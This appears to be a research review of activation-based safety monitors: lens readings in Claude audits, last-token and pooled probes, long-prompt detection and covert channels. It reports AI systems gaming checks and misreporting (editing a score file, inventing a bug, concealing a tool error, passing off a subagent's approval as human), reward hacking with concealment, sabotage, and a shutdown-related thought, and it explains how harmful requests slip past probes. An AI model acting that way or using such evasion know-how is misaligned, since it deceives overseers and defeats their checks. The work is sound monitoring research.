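An auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 made-up search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model's reply left out these results and described invented research progress instead. At a position inside the search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took the results for an attack, though its reply gave no sign of this.

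The table gives four cases from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release.

| What the model did | Where the word appeared | Word |
|---|---|---|
| Invented a software bug after failing to find one | The comma where it changed its plan | "panic" |
| Edited a file of scores instead of improving the system | Part of a field name, while typing false values | "manipulation" |
| Replaced a tool's wrong result without saying so | The start of the tool call | "hiding" |
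| Presented a subagent's approval as a human's | The message reporting the approval | "fraud" |

The researchers picked out these words knowing what the model had done, and did not test whether removing them changed its behaviour. A suspicious word can also have an innocent explanation. "Hiding" appeared before the tool had returned anything, and Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to instructions that described tool calls as private.

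They then examined two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. The first had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When it was given 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" in its activations at the start of its reply. The signal was strongest when the researchers made the reply begin with "I" and read the activations at that token. For a request to check credit card numbers, these words dominated layers 62 to 75, where the lens showed "code" and "request" for a comparison model. The lens showed no such signal on requests that didn't involve coding.

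The signal was already present after the model had trained on documents describing the cheating, before any training rewarded it for cheating. The words might therefore reflect the subject of those documents as much as an intention to deceive, and no intervention tested which explanation is correct.

The second model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that graded its answers, and to conceal this. At the start of its replies, "reward" or "bias" consistently appeared among the top 25 words in the middle and later layers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in the comparison model, and neither showed up in the misbehaving model with the logit lens. Nanda was impressed, because uncovering this objective had taken many researchers a while, but warns that narrow training can make a model represent its training topic everywhere, which might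 not happen in a model that became misaligned in some other way. As before, the experiment only read the model's activations and did not intervene on them.

An experiment on honesty provides causal evidence. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about its ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask. They then had it summarise, without interruption, work in which an agent had invented a bug. The training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, and made words such as "ethical" and "honestly" more common in the lens over the last 30 positions of the prompt. Removing 176 directions for such words in the middle and later layers raised the score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. Nanda's objection to the blackmail experiment could apply here, since the removal also makes the model less likely to write those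 words.

### Where a monitor should look

A monitor that reads only the answer would miss the warning at "is", the suspicion inside the search results and the signs of a staged test in the emails. It should therefore also cover user messages, tool results and routine output, where a decision can occur at a field name or a comma.

A monitor that reads the lens only at the end of the prompt can miss earlier concepts, because the lens's contents change quickly. The lens typically finds about 25 active directions at a position, but Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that many of them may describe the same thing. When a model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words read so far at any comma, counting all the middle and later layers together. When the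 list moved from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the lens within a few words.

Gurnee and colleagues trained an extension of the lens that produces short phrases instead of single words. At most positions, the phrases resembled the text about to follow. At full stops, line breaks and the ends of messages, they were often comments on the situation. At the time stamp of the email announcing the shutdown, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion".

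Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found something similar in Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does this mean". These tokens appeared on ambiguous sentences, especially at punctuation. Pushing the states away from them made the model miss puns and rhymes more often, but only when done at several positions.

### What the lens misses

Like the logit lens, the basic Jacobian lens can list only single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". Even a correct list doesn't show how its concepts relate. For example, "fraud" might refer to something the model has noticed or something it is about to commit.

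The lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, either because the model has not yet formed concepts it could put into words or because the lens can't read them there. The formula uses the final layer as its target, but for Sonnet 4.5 the researchers measured effects on the second-to-last layer because including the last sometimes added noise. They report broadly the same findings either way.

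Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and recommends it more for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. The Qwen replication found several of the main effects, but its poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of mistakes or the model's weaker abilities.

The set of concepts the lens can list also leaves out most of what a model represents. The active directions account for at most 10% of the variation in the states. When Gurnee and colleagues split the states into a large dictionary of features, at most about 15% of the features at any layer belonged to this set, leaving aside those that only prompt the next word.

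Some computation that the lens doesn't show still affects behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage with line breaks in the right places, which requires tracking the length of each line, yet no numbers appear in the lens until someone asks for the length. Conversely, the lens shows "Spanish" as the model continues a Spanish passage, but replacing it with "French" doesn't stop the model from writing Spanish. The same replacement does change the model's answer when someone asks what language the passage is in. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become routine enough to bypass these concepts in the same way, and a monitor built on the lens would then have nothing to detect.

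## Safety probes that read only the last token of a prompt

The Jacobian lens revealed telling concepts throughout user messages and tool results, but many safety probes read only the last token of the prompt. That position can draw on the whole prompt, and a monitor that reads it can act before the model generates any harmful text. The probe also runs once per prompt instead of thousands of times. Reading one position suits the training data too, since labels usually mark a whole prompt as harmful or harmless without identifying the words responsible.

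Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, built a safety system called SafeSwitch around such readings. One small classifier estimates the probability that an instruction is harmful, and another estimates the probability that the model will comply. SafeSwitch multiplies them:

p(unsafe reply) = p(harmful instruction) × p(compliance)

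If the product exceeds 0.5, the system adjusts the model's output layer so that the model refuses and explains why. Han and colleagues measure the computation needed for a reading as i + l/L passes through the model, where i is the number of reply tokens generated first, l is the layer and L is the total number of layers. A reading taken halfway through the layers before the reply starts takes half a pass, and waiting for three tokens adds three passes. In Llama-3.1-8B, classifiers in the last few layers scored above 85% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, before the model had written anything.

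Waiting for three tokens raised the combined score above 90%, but only the compliance classifier benefited. The harmfulness classifier became much worse when it read states in the reply, so the combined version still reads harmfulness at the end of the prompt. Because the two estimates are multiplied, a low harmfulness estimate can decide the outcome alone. If it is 0.17, the product can't exceed 0.17, however likely the model is to comply.

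Han and colleagues noticed that their classifiers often missed a harmful query placed among harmless ones. A later study measured how often similar failures occur.

### Harmful requests inside longer prompts

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested last-token probes on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Doda used the probe released with SafeSwitch for Llama and trained matching probes for Mistral and OLMo3. The training data contained only plain harmful requests and harmless prompts. The tests used new harmful requests, the same requests embedded in other text, and XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The table shows how often the probes flagged each kind of prompt.

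| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests, embedded | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless prompts (XSTest) | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The requests did not change, so the surrounding text must have caused the drop. The probes flagged at least 96% of the plain requests in two other collections, so unfamiliar requests were not the problem. A lower threshold would catch more of the embedded requests, but the probes already raised false alarms on a quarter to a third of the XSTest prompts.

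Of the 900 embedded requests, the probes missed 250 in Llama, 118 in Mistral and 328 in OLMo3. Doda then ran the unchanged probes at every position of the missed prompts. Doda also searched each prompt for the original request's exact token sequence and found it in 87, 65 and 127 cases, respectively. In all of these cases, the probe fired on the request itself.

In the prompts the probe missed, its highest score on the request averaged 0.998 in Llama and Mistral and 0.946 in OLMo3, but its score at the last token averaged only 0.12 to 0.17. On plain harmful requests, the score stayed high to the end, averaging at least 0.88. The search found the request in only 35% to 55% of the missed prompts, so the result may not hold for the others.

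### Two fixes that failed

The probes compress each state to 64 numbers before classifying it, which might be too few, so Doda trained wider versions on the same data. With 1,024 numbers, detection of embedded requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama and from 86.9% to 87.6% in Mistral, but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo3.

To see why, Doda compared the average last-token state of the missed prompts with that of harmless training prompts. Call the difference d, and let Πd be the part of it that lies within the 64 directions the probe can read. The share of the difference visible to the probe is

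E(d) = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²

This share was 2.4% to 3.5%. The states of these models have 4,096 dimensions, so 64 random directions would capture about 1.6%. For the difference between plain harmful and harmless training prompts, the share was 9.0% to 12.6%.

The missed prompts differed from harmless ones at the last token, but mostly in directions the probe could barely read. Much of the difference may come from the surrounding text and be unrelated to harm. A wider probe can read more directions, but training it on plain requests won't teach it that the additional directions indicate harm.

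Because the probe fires on the request, taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt flagged every embedded request, but it also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt, in all three models. Taking the maximum gives a probe a chance to be wrong at every token. A probe that fired by mistake on 5% of tokens, independently, would flag 92% of harmless 50-token prompts. The training data for these probes also included no states from the middle of a prompt, unlike that of monitors trained from the start to combine many positions.

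In Llama, the highest score in each XSTest prompt averaged 0.998, the same as on the embedded requests. The probe fired on every request it could be tested on, but this is less impressive because it also fires somewhere in every harmless prompt. Doda compared scores on the requests with the score at the last token, not with scores on harmless passages of the same length. The experiment shows that the score falls before the last token, but not that the probe had recognised the request.

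### A model of the whole prompt

Doda's next approach was to look at how the states change over the course of a prompt. It uses a hidden Markov model, which treats a sequence as switching between a few unobserved conditions, each of which tends to produce certain values. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the language model on equal numbers of plain harmful and harmless training prompts, and save the state at every token.
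2. Find the 64 directions along which these states vary most (principal component analysis), and reduce each state to its 64 coordinates.
3. Fit one hidden Markov model to the harmful sequences and another to the harmless ones. Each has two conditions, with an average and a spread for every coordinate, and probabilities of switching between them from one token to the next.
4. For a new prompt, take the T tokens of the user's text, reduce their states to z_1, …, z_T, and compute

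   s = (1/T) [log p_harmful(z_1, …, z_T) − log p_harmless(z_1, …, z_T)]

5. Flag the prompt if s exceeds the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the training prompts.

A higher score means the sequence looks more like the harmful training prompts than the harmless ones. Dividing by T keeps the score from growing just because a prompt has more tokens.

| Model | Missed requests recovered | All embedded requests flagged | Harmless prompts flagged (XSTest) |
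|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 236 of 250 | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 106 of 118 | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 310 of 328 | 97.0% | 6.0% |

The trajectory model detected more embedded requests than the last-token probes and raised less than half as many false alarms, although neither was trained on embedded requests. Information that the probes did not recover from the last-token state was therefore still available across the prompt.

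It is less clear what that information was. Doda did not test harmless requests embedded in the same kinds of text, so the model may have been reacting partly to the text around the request. Prompt length could matter too, since longer prompts tended to score higher within five of the six sets Doda checked, with rank correlations between 0.25 and 0.48. The results also don't show that token order matters, because the trajectory model differs from the probe in other ways. It reads more positions and compresses the states differently, and its 64 directions captured between 11.5% and 33.7% of the difference that the probe could barely read.

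Doda presents the trajectory model as a diagnostic tool, not a detector ready for deployment, and warns against treating its hidden conditions as real safety states inside the language model.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

A last-token probe might also fail because the model's state at that token reflects what the model is going to do more than it reflects the request. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the reply begins, so the last token of the prompt is usually one of these, a few positions after the user's own last token.

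Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the model's states at the user's last token and at the last template token. They first located two clusters of states, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it accepted. Then they checked which cluster was closer to the exceptions, which were harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the user's last token, the exceptions were closer to the cluster that matched their harmfulness. At the last template token, they were closer to the cluster that matched whether the model would refuse them. Of the neighbouring positions that were also checked, none grouped instructions by harmfulness as the user's last token did.

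This is a problem for a monitor because the harmful requests it most needs to catch are the ones the model is about to accept, and at the last template token those look the most like harmless requests.

The researchers found the clusters by reading hidden states, so they also tested what happens when those states are changed. They took the average difference between harmful and harmless instructions at the user's last token as a harmfulness direction, and compared it with a refusal direction from the template token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. They then asked models whether an instruction could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction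 left it at "No".

A reader of the researchers' online post objected that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal. The refusal direction might simply make the word "No" more likely, so an unchanged "No" would be weak evidence of the model's judgement. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction does seem to work shallowly, by triggering words that express refusal. An example in their conference slides is stronger evidence of this. The request was harmful, but the refusal direction produced "No", which would mean the request was harmless. A direction that represented harm should have favoured "Certainly".

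The last token can evidently hold information about harm as well as refusal, so the division between the two positions isn't absolute. In the tests by Han and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 58% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, from which Doda took the plain requests. The last-token probe flagged 95% of those plain requests, so it must have flagged many that the model would have accepted. Perhaps the models were about to accept the embedded requests that the probes missed, but Doda didn't record the models' replies.

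The separation also varies between models. Across five model families, *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest separation in Llama and Gemma and the weakest in Mistral and Qwen, although its layer-by-layer results for Qwen show little overlap between the two directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were most alike around layer 12 and furthest apart in the late layers, so a probe's layer can matter as much as its position. Chua and colleagues also found harmful requests that looked harmless at both prompt positions but could be told apart from harmless ones once the model had begun to reply.

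### Test-awareness that fades at the last token

Safety researchers also want to know whether a model can tell a test from real use, since it might behave better when tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this distinction in six open models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). The prompts in each pair differed only in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or to an evaluator. They averaged the differences between the pairs' last-token states to get a direction, then scored each new prompt by how far its last-token state lay along that direction. The new prompts came from real conversations and from MASK, a test of honesty.

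The measure of success was how often the score ranked a randomly chosen real conversation above a randomly chosen test prompt, where guessing gives 50%. All six models exceeded 70% at their best layer. But in Nemotron, a model with 49 billion parameters, the figure was about 80% in the earliest layers and close to 50% in most of the others. A monitor that read the last token in the middle of this network would have done little better than guessing.

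The researchers therefore also averaged the score over every token of Nemotron's prompts. This average separated the two kinds of prompt from the middle layers onward, but in the wrong direction, with real conversations ranking higher only about 30% of the time, so a monitor with a threshold set on other tests would have done worse than chance on this one.

Heidari and colleagues suggest that Nemotron's later training may have spread the signal more thinly across the prompt. They tried averaging over the prompt only because the last token had failed in this model, and they leave a systematic comparison to future work. The real conversations and test prompts also differed in topic, style and length, and any of these differences could have affected the average. The result is good evidence that the choice of position can change a probe's output, but weaker evidence that the average measured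 test-awareness.

### Reading template tokens on purpose

Some researchers deliberately choose template tokens. Like filler tokens, these are the same in every conversation, so their states differ only because of what precedes them.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and probes the model's internal states at those tokens. In several model families, these probes separated harmful from harmless replies with over 99.5% accuracy and consistently outperformed probes on the last token the model had written. The researchers think that training models to refuse at the start of a turn has taught them to gather evidence about safety at these tokens.

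This doesn't conflict with Doda's results, because the inserted tokens come after part of the reply, so their states can reflect more evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' plots of Llama's states, the harmful and harmless cases still overlapped just after the prompt and became easier to separate as the reply grew longer. The researchers conclude that the prompt's final state is sometimes not enough.

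Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, examined the template token that hands over to the model's reply and found that its states vary in relatively few ways. The measure was the participation ratio,

(λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …)

where each λ is the variance of the states along one principal direction. Fifteen directions with equal variance give a ratio of 15, and a single dominant direction gives a ratio near 1. At the handover token, the ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models. At ordinary words in three of them, it was above 33.

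A low ratio doesn't mean other information is absent, since a direction can matter even if the states vary little along it. In the OLMo model that Reblitz-Richardson studied most closely, the refusal direction was in the lowest tenth of directions by variance. The usual test for moral content also stopped working at the handover token. Directions known to represent moral content scored between 0.40 and 0.47 there, while unrelated directions could reach 0.56, so a low score wasn't evidence that moral content was missing.

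A probe's failure at one template token is similarly hard to interpret. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, had a Gemma model choose between two routes through a symbolic map, then tried to decode a point on the route the model had rejected. The probe read the last template token before the answer and had to be right in both of two related maps. It succeeded in 2.0% of cases, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only features of the text and the model's choice. Later checks showed that the probe couldn't reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the model represented the rejected route, at that token or anywhere else.

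## How monitors combine scores from many positions, and what that loses

A monitor that reads every position doesn't depend on the last token, but it has to turn thousands of scores into one decision. Taking the highest score made Doda's probes flag every harmless XSTest prompt. Other ways of combining scores make different mistakes, depending on the text's length and how the evidence is spread over it.

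### Six rules on one example

Suppose a linear probe gives position j the score s_j = w · h_j, where h_j is the model's state at that position and a positive score indicates danger. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways to pool the scores of a text with n positions. The table shows the result of each method for a 1,000-position prompt where ten adjacent positions score +6 and the other 990 score −2.

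| Rule | Pooled score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | s_n | −2, unless the ten positions end the prompt |
| Mean | (s_1 + … + s_n) / n | −1.92 |
| Maximum | max_j s_j | +6 |
| Softmax-weighted | Σ e^(s_j/φ) s_j / Σ e^(s_j/φ) | 5.74 with φ = 1 |
| Attention-weighted | Σ e^(q·h_j) (v·h_j) / Σ e^(q·h_j) | Depends on q and v |
| Maximum of rolling means | max_i (s_i + … + s_(i+T−1)) / T | −0.4 with T = 50 |

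With an alarm threshold of zero, the mean and the rolling mean would both miss the ten positions. The settings matter as much as the choice of rule. The softmax-weighted score is close to the maximum at a low temperature φ and close to the mean at a high one. At φ = 5, the value McKenzie and colleagues used, the score in this example drops to −1.62. Their rolling window of 40 tokens gives exactly 0, and a window of ten would give +6.

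The attention rule has two learned vectors. The query q determines how much weight each position gets, and v sets the score it contributes. Suppose v gives the same scores as w. If q · h_j is the same everywhere, the result is the mean. If q · h_j is 5 higher at the ten alarming positions than elsewhere, they get 60% of the weight and the pooled score is 2.8. If it is 5 lower there, they have almost no effect and the pooled score is almost exactly −2.

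Rolling means also depend on the high-scoring tokens being close together. If the ten positions were 100 tokens apart, the mean, the maximum and the softmax-weighted score would stay the same, but the highest 50-token average would fall to −1.84. A single high-scoring full stop among ordinary words would get the same low score.

### The price of the maximum

A probe that fires by mistake on only 0.1% of tokens looks accurate. But if the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in 1,000 harmless tokens is

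1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, keeping that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about one token in 90 million.

Neighbouring tokens' states have much in common, so mistakes at those tokens are unlikely to be independent. Gao points out that without independence, an error rate of p per reading tells us only that the chance of at least one error in n readings is between p and np (capped at 100%). For the 1,000 tokens above, that range is 0.1% to 100%, so a designer has to measure false alarms on whole prompts.

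Taking the maximum can also apply a probe to kinds of position that were absent from its training data. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) scored every token with directions fitted only at the last token. Taking the maximum of these scores ranked texts less accurately than using the last token's score in all six comparisons, and on truthfulness it lowered the AUROC by up to 0.10. The AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The study did not fit directions to all tokens, so some of the loss may come from scoring positions that the directions were not fitted to, and not from the maximum itself.

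### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o generated the training examples. The researchers tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations with real users.

The attention, softmax and mean rules did best, with only small differences between them, while using the last token consistently did poorly. The researchers think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The maximum and rolling maximum did nearly as well as the best rules on medical data, where a few specific words may be enough to judge the stakes.

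Hand-written examples showed how pooling can go wrong even under the attention rule, which McKenzie and colleagues chose as their best:

- A harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors triggered the probe. Without the word "emergency", it did not.
- A request for a holiday itinerary in Barcelona, followed by a request for instructions on harassing people, could score lower than the harmful part alone.
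- In a request about a signal jammer, v gave "jammer" a high score, but q put most of the weight on "research" and "purposes". The probe classified the request as low-stakes.

In the jammer example, the evidence was readable at one position, but the pooling rule discarded it. Across the test datasets, the probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91. But with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model reading the text caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter and having a language model examine the uncertain cases.

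### Prompts of nearly a million tokens

The texts in that study had at most about 4,000 tokens. Google's Gemini accepts about a million, and Kramár and colleagues tested how well probes trained on short prompts work on very long ones. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using attack prompts of under 10,000 tokens. To make the long prompts, they placed harmful and harmless requests before, after or among whole code repositories. The harmless versions averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

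They set each probe's threshold on short prompts, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The table shows the results on long prompts.

| Method | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, then the maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |
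| Attention, trained on long prompts as well | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean failed because a short request makes up a tiny fraction of such a prompt. Attention failed for a similar reason. In the worked example, a query that favoured the ten alarming positions gave them 60% of the weight among 1,000 tokens. The same query would give them less than 0.2% among 900,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs, but in their results the probes raised no false alarms and missed most attacks.

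Their selected probe computes an attention-weighted average inside each window of ten tokens and then takes the highest:

v̄_t = (α_(t−9) v_(t−9) + … + α_t v_t) / (α_(t−9) + … + α_t)

score = max_t v̄_t

Here α_j is the attention weight at position j and v_j is its score. Dividing by the sum of the weights inside the window prevents text elsewhere from diluting the result, however long the prompt is. Averaging before taking the maximum also reduces the chance that one stray token causes an alarm. If the alarming content is at a single full stop, the window can still pick it up, provided the query gives more weight to that full stop than to its nine neighbours.

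The selected probe was much weaker on conversations that turn malicious over several turns, missing 26% of them. A ten-token window can't compare one turn with another, so the probe relies on what the model has already gathered into the states within that window. Across all nine test sets, the probe's weighted error was 2.6%, compared with 3.5% for plain attention, 6.2% for the mean and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text.

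Training on long prompts also fixed the attention probe, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. On ordinary classification tasks where the training and test texts were alike, plain attention did slightly better than the windowed version. The windows therefore help mainly when the monitor is used on prompts much longer than those it was trained on.

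Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest, about 8% of prompts. The combination cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made fewer errors, though the margins of error overlap. Kramár and colleagues do not specify which pooling rule Google's deployed probes use.

### Positions that a learned probe may ignore

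An attention probe learns from its training examples which positions to weight. Write a_j for the query's score at position j, α_j for the resulting share of the weight and f for the pooled score. Raising a_j changes f at the rate

∂f/∂a_j = α_j (v_j − f)

Training shifts weight toward positions whose values are above the current pooled score f when the example is dangerous, which raises f, and toward positions whose values are below f when the example is harmless. If a kind of position has the same value in both kinds of example, any weight there only dilutes the difference between their scores, and training tends to move that weight elsewhere.

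The results in Bajwa and Poesio (2026), *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, fit this account. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect sycophancy (agreement with a user's false claim). The training replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final answer, such as whether Bishkek is in Germany or Kyrgyzstan. In one example, the attention probe put 38% of its weight on the answer token. Last-token probes did best on this task, and averaging did worst.

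The ranking of pooling rules changed when Bajwa and Poesio trained probes on high-stakes conversations. On real conversations, the three probes that used every token had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.77, while the two last-token probes scored 0.69. They conclude that the best pooling rule depends on the data.

It seems to follow that an attention probe could learn to ignore a position that later matters, though none of these studies tests this. Suppose every dangerous prompt in the training data contains an obviously dangerous phrase. The probe can learn to weight those phrases heavily and give little weight to the full stops after them, which add little information. If a user later describes a dangerous plan in harmless-sounding words, and the model combines them into something recognisably dangerous only at the full stop, the probe would miss it.

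The query weights each position by its state, not its token, so a full stop might still receive weight if its state resembled that of a dangerous phrase. A researcher could check this by training one probe on prompts where the danger is readable at the words and another on prompts where it is readable only at the punctuation that follows. Testing both on new prompts of each kind would show whether the first probe misses danger that is readable only at the punctuation.

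Learned weights can also fail because of the training data. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention pooling consistently did worse than averaging when the training data contained few safety violations. Giving violations and harmless examples equal influence on training helped a great deal, but attention pooling still did worse than averaging.

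### From scores to alarms

Gao distinguishes a probe from an alarm policy, which also includes a pooling rule, a threshold and a decision about what counts as one case. A monitor may have many chances to raise an alarm during a single AI agent task. If each reading has a 5% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, a task with ten readings has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and this per-task rate matters to someone who has to review each flagged task.

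Gao therefore sets the threshold using the highest score in each harmless case. This requires enough independent cases. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m harmless cases. The chance that the true false-alarm rate still exceeds α is at most (1 − α)^m, so keeping that chance below δ requires

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Gao's procedure requires at least 59 harmless cases to set a threshold that keeps false alarms within 5% at 95% confidence. One of Gao's four tests, in which an agent used business software through a web browser, had only 23, so the procedure set no threshold for it.

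Even a threshold set on enough cases can produce more false alarms than intended if later tasks differ from those cases. In the test with planted instructions, thresholds meant to produce at most 10% false alarms produced between 18.7% and 20% for the main activation monitors.

In the same test, the monitor that averaged activations over the whole request caught no unsafe cases at the 5% setting and only four of 38 at the 10% setting. A monitor that read the last token caught 20, but it raised false alarms in 14 of 75 safe cases, while the averaging monitor raised none. The last-token monitor was not clearly better, because the two had very different false-alarm rates.

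### Whether activations add anything to the text

A model's activations are a fixed function of its input, so a probe's practical value depends on whether it can find something that a good reader of the text would miss. Gao's results vary by task. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, adding activations to simple word-based features raised detection of high-stakes inputs from 38% to 64%. For predicting refusals, the text baseline also included forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model, and adding activations raised detection from 61% to 72%. In the test with planted instructions, activations added nothing to a similarly strong baseline.

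In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested whether a monitor needs the states from the original run. They trained monitors to predict whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction planted in a tool's output. Some monitors read the original cached states. Others read states that the same model computed from a paraphrase, the same words in a different chat format, or the same conversation with an added system prompt. They trained a separate monitor for each condition.

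In Qwen3-14B, the AUROC was 0.96 with the original states, 0.95 with the reformatted text and 0.88 with the paraphrase. Across models and tasks, the original states beat the best alternative by at most 0.014. The advantage was larger when paraphrasing the prompt changed the model's behaviour, which is where one would expect the exact computation to matter. All the monitors used the same model's internal states, so the experiment doesn't compare activations with an independent reader, but it suggests that a monitor can recover most of the relevant information by having the model read the text again.

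Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared probes directly with strong text readers. They trained the probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled for whether the assistant had knowingly said something false, then used them to detect sabotage by coding agents. After each action, they appended a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for, and supplied the answer "No" or "Yes". They applied the probe to the activations at the question and answer, and compared its scores for the two answers.

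This approach avoids pooling over a long transcript because the question comes after the evidence, so the model's attention can gather the relevant evidence at the question's position.

The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of sabotage tests and 98.0% on another, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the strongest language models that read the agent's actions. Those models did not see the agent's reasoning or system prompt, while the probes read the agent's activations, which could reflect its instructions. But a probe could not have scored this well just by detecting that the agent had a hidden task, because the steps before the sabotage began counted as harmless.

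In a second experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect lies that can't be identified from the text. They took two models trained to have different hidden goals and had both deny having one of those goals, so one model was lying and the other was telling the truth. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. This doesn't contradict Gao's argument, which concerns a single model with fixed weights. Here the two models had different weights, which a reader of the transcript can't see.

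A developer can reuse a text monitor when the model changes. An activation monitor may need new tests or a new probe after an update because, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out, it depends on how a particular version of the model represents information.

### When the same request gets a different verdict

A probe can classify the same request differently from one run to the next, even without an update. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result. That order can depend on how many requests the hardware processes together.

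Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and varied the batch size and numerical precision. Between runs, 0.076% of verdicts changed at the last token of the prompt, compared with 2.8% at the twentieth generated token.

Most of the increase came from changes in the text. Small rounding differences sometimes led the model to choose a different token, and the two runs diverged from there. With 16-bit numbers (bfloat16), changing only the batch size left the runs on different tokens in a quarter of cases by the twentieth token. At positions where the tokens differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where they matched. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size changed none of 201,960 verdicts.

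Most of these changes did not show up in overall accuracy, because about as many verdicts flipped in one direction as in the other. At the twentieth token, accuracy changed by an average of only 0.31 percentage points. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts case by case.

The probes detected spam and the sentiment of film reviews, which are easy tasks. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, since their cases are harder and their thresholds stricter. Each probe also read only one position, so pooling remains untested. Averaging should cancel some of the rounding noise, but a maximum depends on one position, so a small change there could push it across the threshold. Neither rule can correct for a change in the generated text. To get a repeatable result for a reply, an operator could save the text and rerun it through the model under fixed settings before applying the probe.

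## How computer security finds and bounds covert channels

Reading more token positions or pooling them better helps a monitor only with evidence that its designer expected. Computer security has long dealt with information that travels by paths nobody designed for it. Analysts list the paths, estimate how much information each could carry, and close or narrow the worst ones, rather than trying to read every message. The same approach might also suit a model's internal states.

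### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program, such as a tax calculator, on private data. The customer has evidence to complain with if the program gives wrong answers, but will usually never know if it secretly passes the data to the program's owner. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

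Lampson thought it impractical to prevent leaks by forbidding a program from calling any other program, including the operating system. But he showed that innocent-looking requests to the operating system are enough for a leak. Many systems prevent a program from writing to a file while another program has it open for reading. Suppose the tax program may read a certain file but not change it, while its owner may do both. The tax program opens the file to send a 1 and leaves it closed to send a 0. The owner's program then tries to open the file for writing, and an error means 1. With two more files to signal "bit ready" and "bit received", the tax program can send any amount of data without writing to a file.

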